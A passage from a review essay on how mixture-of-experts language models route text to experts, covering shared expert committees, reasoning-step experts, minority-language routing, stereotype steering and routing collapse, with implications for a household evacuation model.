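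Wang and colleagues measured agreement between two domains by dividing the number of experts on both domains' top lists by the number on either list. Two lists of eight with seven experts in common would score 0.78. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. In each layer, they also found a "standing committee" of one to five experts that ranked near the top in almost every domain. These committees received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. Expert use was very unequal, with Gini coefficients of 0.90 to 0.95, where 0 means equal use. But a router that always split its weight evenly among the same eight of 64 experts would score 0.875, so this result mostly repeats the finding about overlap.

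In the paper's tables, committees had more than half the routing weight in 10 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 26 layers and 5 of Qwen3's 48. In OLMoE they never exceeded 44%. These figures don't support the paper's description of committees as taking the majority of the routing.

The set-up also favoured similar routing across subjects. Wang and colleagues read the routing at the last token of each question, when the model is about to pick one of the listed answers, whatever the subject. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of a model's internal states, which need not match human categories. If questions about law and physics leave the model in similar states just before it answers, they will go to similar experts.

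Wang and colleagues repeated the audit of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees. Of the 28 members in the layers they list, only 8 also belong to the same layer's committee for exam questions. So the committee seems to depend on the kind of text, even if it doesn't depend much on the subject of an exam.

Switching off the committee of experts in a single layer cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on which of three representative layers was tested. In more than a third of cases, the model gave no answer. Wang and colleagues didn't test switching off other experts for comparison, so it isn't clear how much more the committees matter than other experts do. They suggest that load balancing may work against a natural tendency to centralise.

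Another way to look for subjects is to check what an expert's inputs have in common. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) did this for gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state down into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick it, then sorted the features into about 50 topics by their descriptions.

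If an expert had a single subject, all 20 of its features should fall into one topic, while 20 features chosen at random would cover about 16.6. Experts averaged 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded both to preprocessor commands in C and to herbs and spices. The topics are so narrow that even a purely medical expert might cover several, so one topic per expert was probably too much to expect, but the experts were still closer to random than to a single subject.

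Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons: topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, and load balancing on small batches spreads each subject over many experts. But the routing isn't arbitrary. A language model given written descriptions of the experts based on these features could predict where each expert was active, with an F1 score of 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.26 for always answering yes.

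An expert that serves both a rare regime and an unrelated common one would be a problem for anyone who wants to adapt a mixture to a new population by changing how much weight each expert gets. Giving more weight to the rare regime would also give more to the common one.

### Experts and kinds of reasoning

A router's choices may be better explained by what a piece of text is doing than by its subject. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) examines this using 1,980 solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote to problems from six datasets covering mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. Another language model labelled each step as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection (checking earlier work) or conclusion.

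For each kind of step, they found the ten experts whose use rose most on one dataset, then tested whether use of those experts could identify the same kind of step on a different dataset. The average AUROC was 0.768, with a high of 0.863 for reflection and only 0.631 for execution. Steps often open with a word that identifies them, such as "Wait", but the average was still 0.72 after they dropped the first five tokens of each step.

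This is good evidence that a router can learn a pattern shared across sources. It sends steps that check earlier work more often to the same experts in both mathematics and code, although nobody trained it to recognise such steps. The association is loose, however, because the ten experts for a kind of step receive 15% to 23% of the routing, compared with 8% under equal use.

Wang and colleagues also changed the routing in four models by suppressing or boosting selected sets of these experts. This shortened the models' output by a median of 30%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Doing the same to random sets of the same size made the output longer in 14 of 16 tests. So the experts influence what the model does, even if each also has other functions.

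These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The committee audit and the study of reasoning steps both include Qwen3-30B-A3B. The same experts can dominate in law and physics while the other active experts change between planning and checking. An expert that responds to checking could also respond to the many unrelated topics that Lasy and colleagues found.

There is more disagreement about whether routing depends on subject at all. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the neurons, or individual units, that make up each expert in six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE. For each domain, the study selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to the output. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15%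 to 24%.

Most neurons specific to one domain were in experts that also served other domains. The router still sent more of a domain's text to the experts where that domain's neurons were overrepresented. In Qwen3, these experts' share of the domain's text was 26 percentage points higher than their share of other text, but in an older Qwen model the difference was under four points.

That is hard to reconcile with an overlap of 0.87 between domains. The most likely explanation is the choice of text. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared subjects within one exam format, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared material as different as chat, code and Chinese. Format has a large effect, since free text and multiple-choice questions from the same domain shared only about 35% of their top neurons. Two groups can also use the same experts but different neurons within them, as may happen with the three cities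 in UniMove's last layers.

### Minority languages and English routing

The distinction between regime and origin has a close parallel in languages. A mathematics problem in Swahili and its English translation come from different sources but require the same calculation.

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how four models routed translated texts. Routing depended heavily on the language in the first and last layers. In the middle layers, different languages used more similar experts, and models had better reading comprehension in languages whose routing was closer to that of English. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between distance from English routing and reading comprehension was between −0.80 and −0.95. The correlation was weakest in GPT-OSS-20B, at −0.40 to −0.60.

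Related languages tend to have similar routing, and *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found the same for languages that share a script. Bandarkar and colleagues report that language relatedness explains only a small part of the correlation between how well a model understands a language and how similar its routing is to English. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on more text in a language both understands it better and processes it more like English.

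They therefore changed the routing in three of the models. First they identified the experts that each model used more for mathematics or medicine in English than for general text. Then they raised those experts' scores in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 to 2.6 points on mathematics in ten languages and by 0.7 to 1.0 points on medicine in 13 languages.

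Results varied a lot between languages. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on Swahili mathematics rose from 52.4% to 62.0%, but Qwen3's accuracy in Thai fell by 4.4 points. With 250 problems per language, some of this variation is noise. The change also lowered accuracy on English mathematics by 0.4 to 2.4 points. Boosting experts outside the middle layers made results worse, as did boosting experts that specialise in languages other than English.

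The improvements suggest that routing by origin was hurting performance in these languages, at least a little. *SARA*, by Dong, Liu and colleagues, also argues that text in rare languages often goes to different experts from text in common ones, so it benefits less from what the model has learned elsewhere. The paper proposes training the router to send the two kinds of text to more similar experts.

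Tarun and colleagues helped Swahili by doing the reverse and giving it experts of its own, but their bonus left every expert available, and strict separation hurt Swahili. A minority language may need some experts for its own vocabulary and grammar and the majority's experts for everything else. Ordinary load balancing may not leave it enough experts of its own. Bandarkar and colleagues found that text in other languages relies on fewer experts than English does. They attribute this to equal use of experts on mostly English text, which makes most of them specialize in English.

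### Demographic content and stereotypes

If a router reacts to the mention of a group, changing that reaction might make the model fairer. Lee and Choi (2026) tested this idea in *Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability*, using a method they call FARE on five models: OLMoE, Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They compared the routing of 576 neutral sentences, such as one about a doctor, with that of 3,280 versions that added a word like "female". The routing shifted in every model, but adding any word would probably shift it somewhat, and a shift isn't harmful in itself.

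FARE lowers the router's scores for the experts that react most. Lee and Choi measured the effect with pairs of sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype, and counted how often the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. An even-handed model would do so half the time. In OLMoE the rate fell from 67.9% to 63.5%, but accuracy on a test of factual questions also fell, from 25.0% to 18.7%. Mixtral and both Qwen models showed no significant change. In DeepSeekMoE the rate fell by two points, which wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

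OLMoE's result doesn't show that FARE had found the right experts, because random changes to the scores lowered the stereotype rate by more than FARE did, 5.3 points on average, and lowered factual accuracy by only 2.7 points. Giving the largest penalties to the *least* sensitive experts worked better still, with a 6.7-point reduction in the stereotype rate and a 1.3-point reduction in accuracy.

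The change did not carry over to what the models wrote either. Lee and Choi checked about 10,000 generated texts each from OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE for toxic language, ran further tests for stereotypes, and found no significant effect on any measure. This may be because the experts' outputs pass through layers that every token shares, which could undo the change before the model produces a word.

The experts that respond to demographic words also contribute to factual accuracy. Switching off the ten most sensitive experts in OLMoE lowered factual accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 0.3 for the ten least sensitive and 2.7 for ten chosen at random. A router's response to a group is therefore weak evidence that any expert specializes in that group.

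### Routing people instead of tokens

A language model routes each token separately in dozens of layers, and each expert is a fragment of one layer, whereas PASM routes each household once, and each expert is a complete formula for the decision. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that their committees handle words that every text needs, such as "the" and "which". A table of survey answers has no equivalent, so their result is no reason to expect a standing committee in an evacuation model. The experts for reasoning steps come from training on enormous amounts of text, so they don't show that a router could find the keen and reluctant regimes in a few hundred households.

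The warning about reading too much into routing statistics carries over, because it has also come up in a study of a small model that predicts something about people. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026) trained a mixture of seven experts on 3,838 utterances to recognise four emotions from speech, transcripts and recorded movement. They tested it on speakers who were not in the training data.

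Without load balancing, the router used the equivalent of 1.88 experts on a typical utterance. This number alone doesn't prove collapse, because a perfect router that sent each case to one suitable expert would score 1. But in the most extreme run, two experts handled 99.1% of the test cases and three handled none.

Hussamuddin and Fayyaz then changed the model to combine speech, text and movement more thoroughly before routing. The number of experts in use rose to 3.25, and the router now sent different emotions to different experts. Average accuracy rose only from 66.5% to 67.8% (p = 0.65). Six runs of each version are too few to rule out a gain of several points, since accuracy varied by up to 13 points between runs of the same model. Among the three runs of the original version with routing records, the one with the most collapsed routing was also the most accurate.

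They conclude that the router was separating the inputs without the experts learning to do different things. In a model this small, the planners could test for that directly by switching off one expert at a time, as Tarun and colleagues did for Swahili, and seeing whose predictions get worse.
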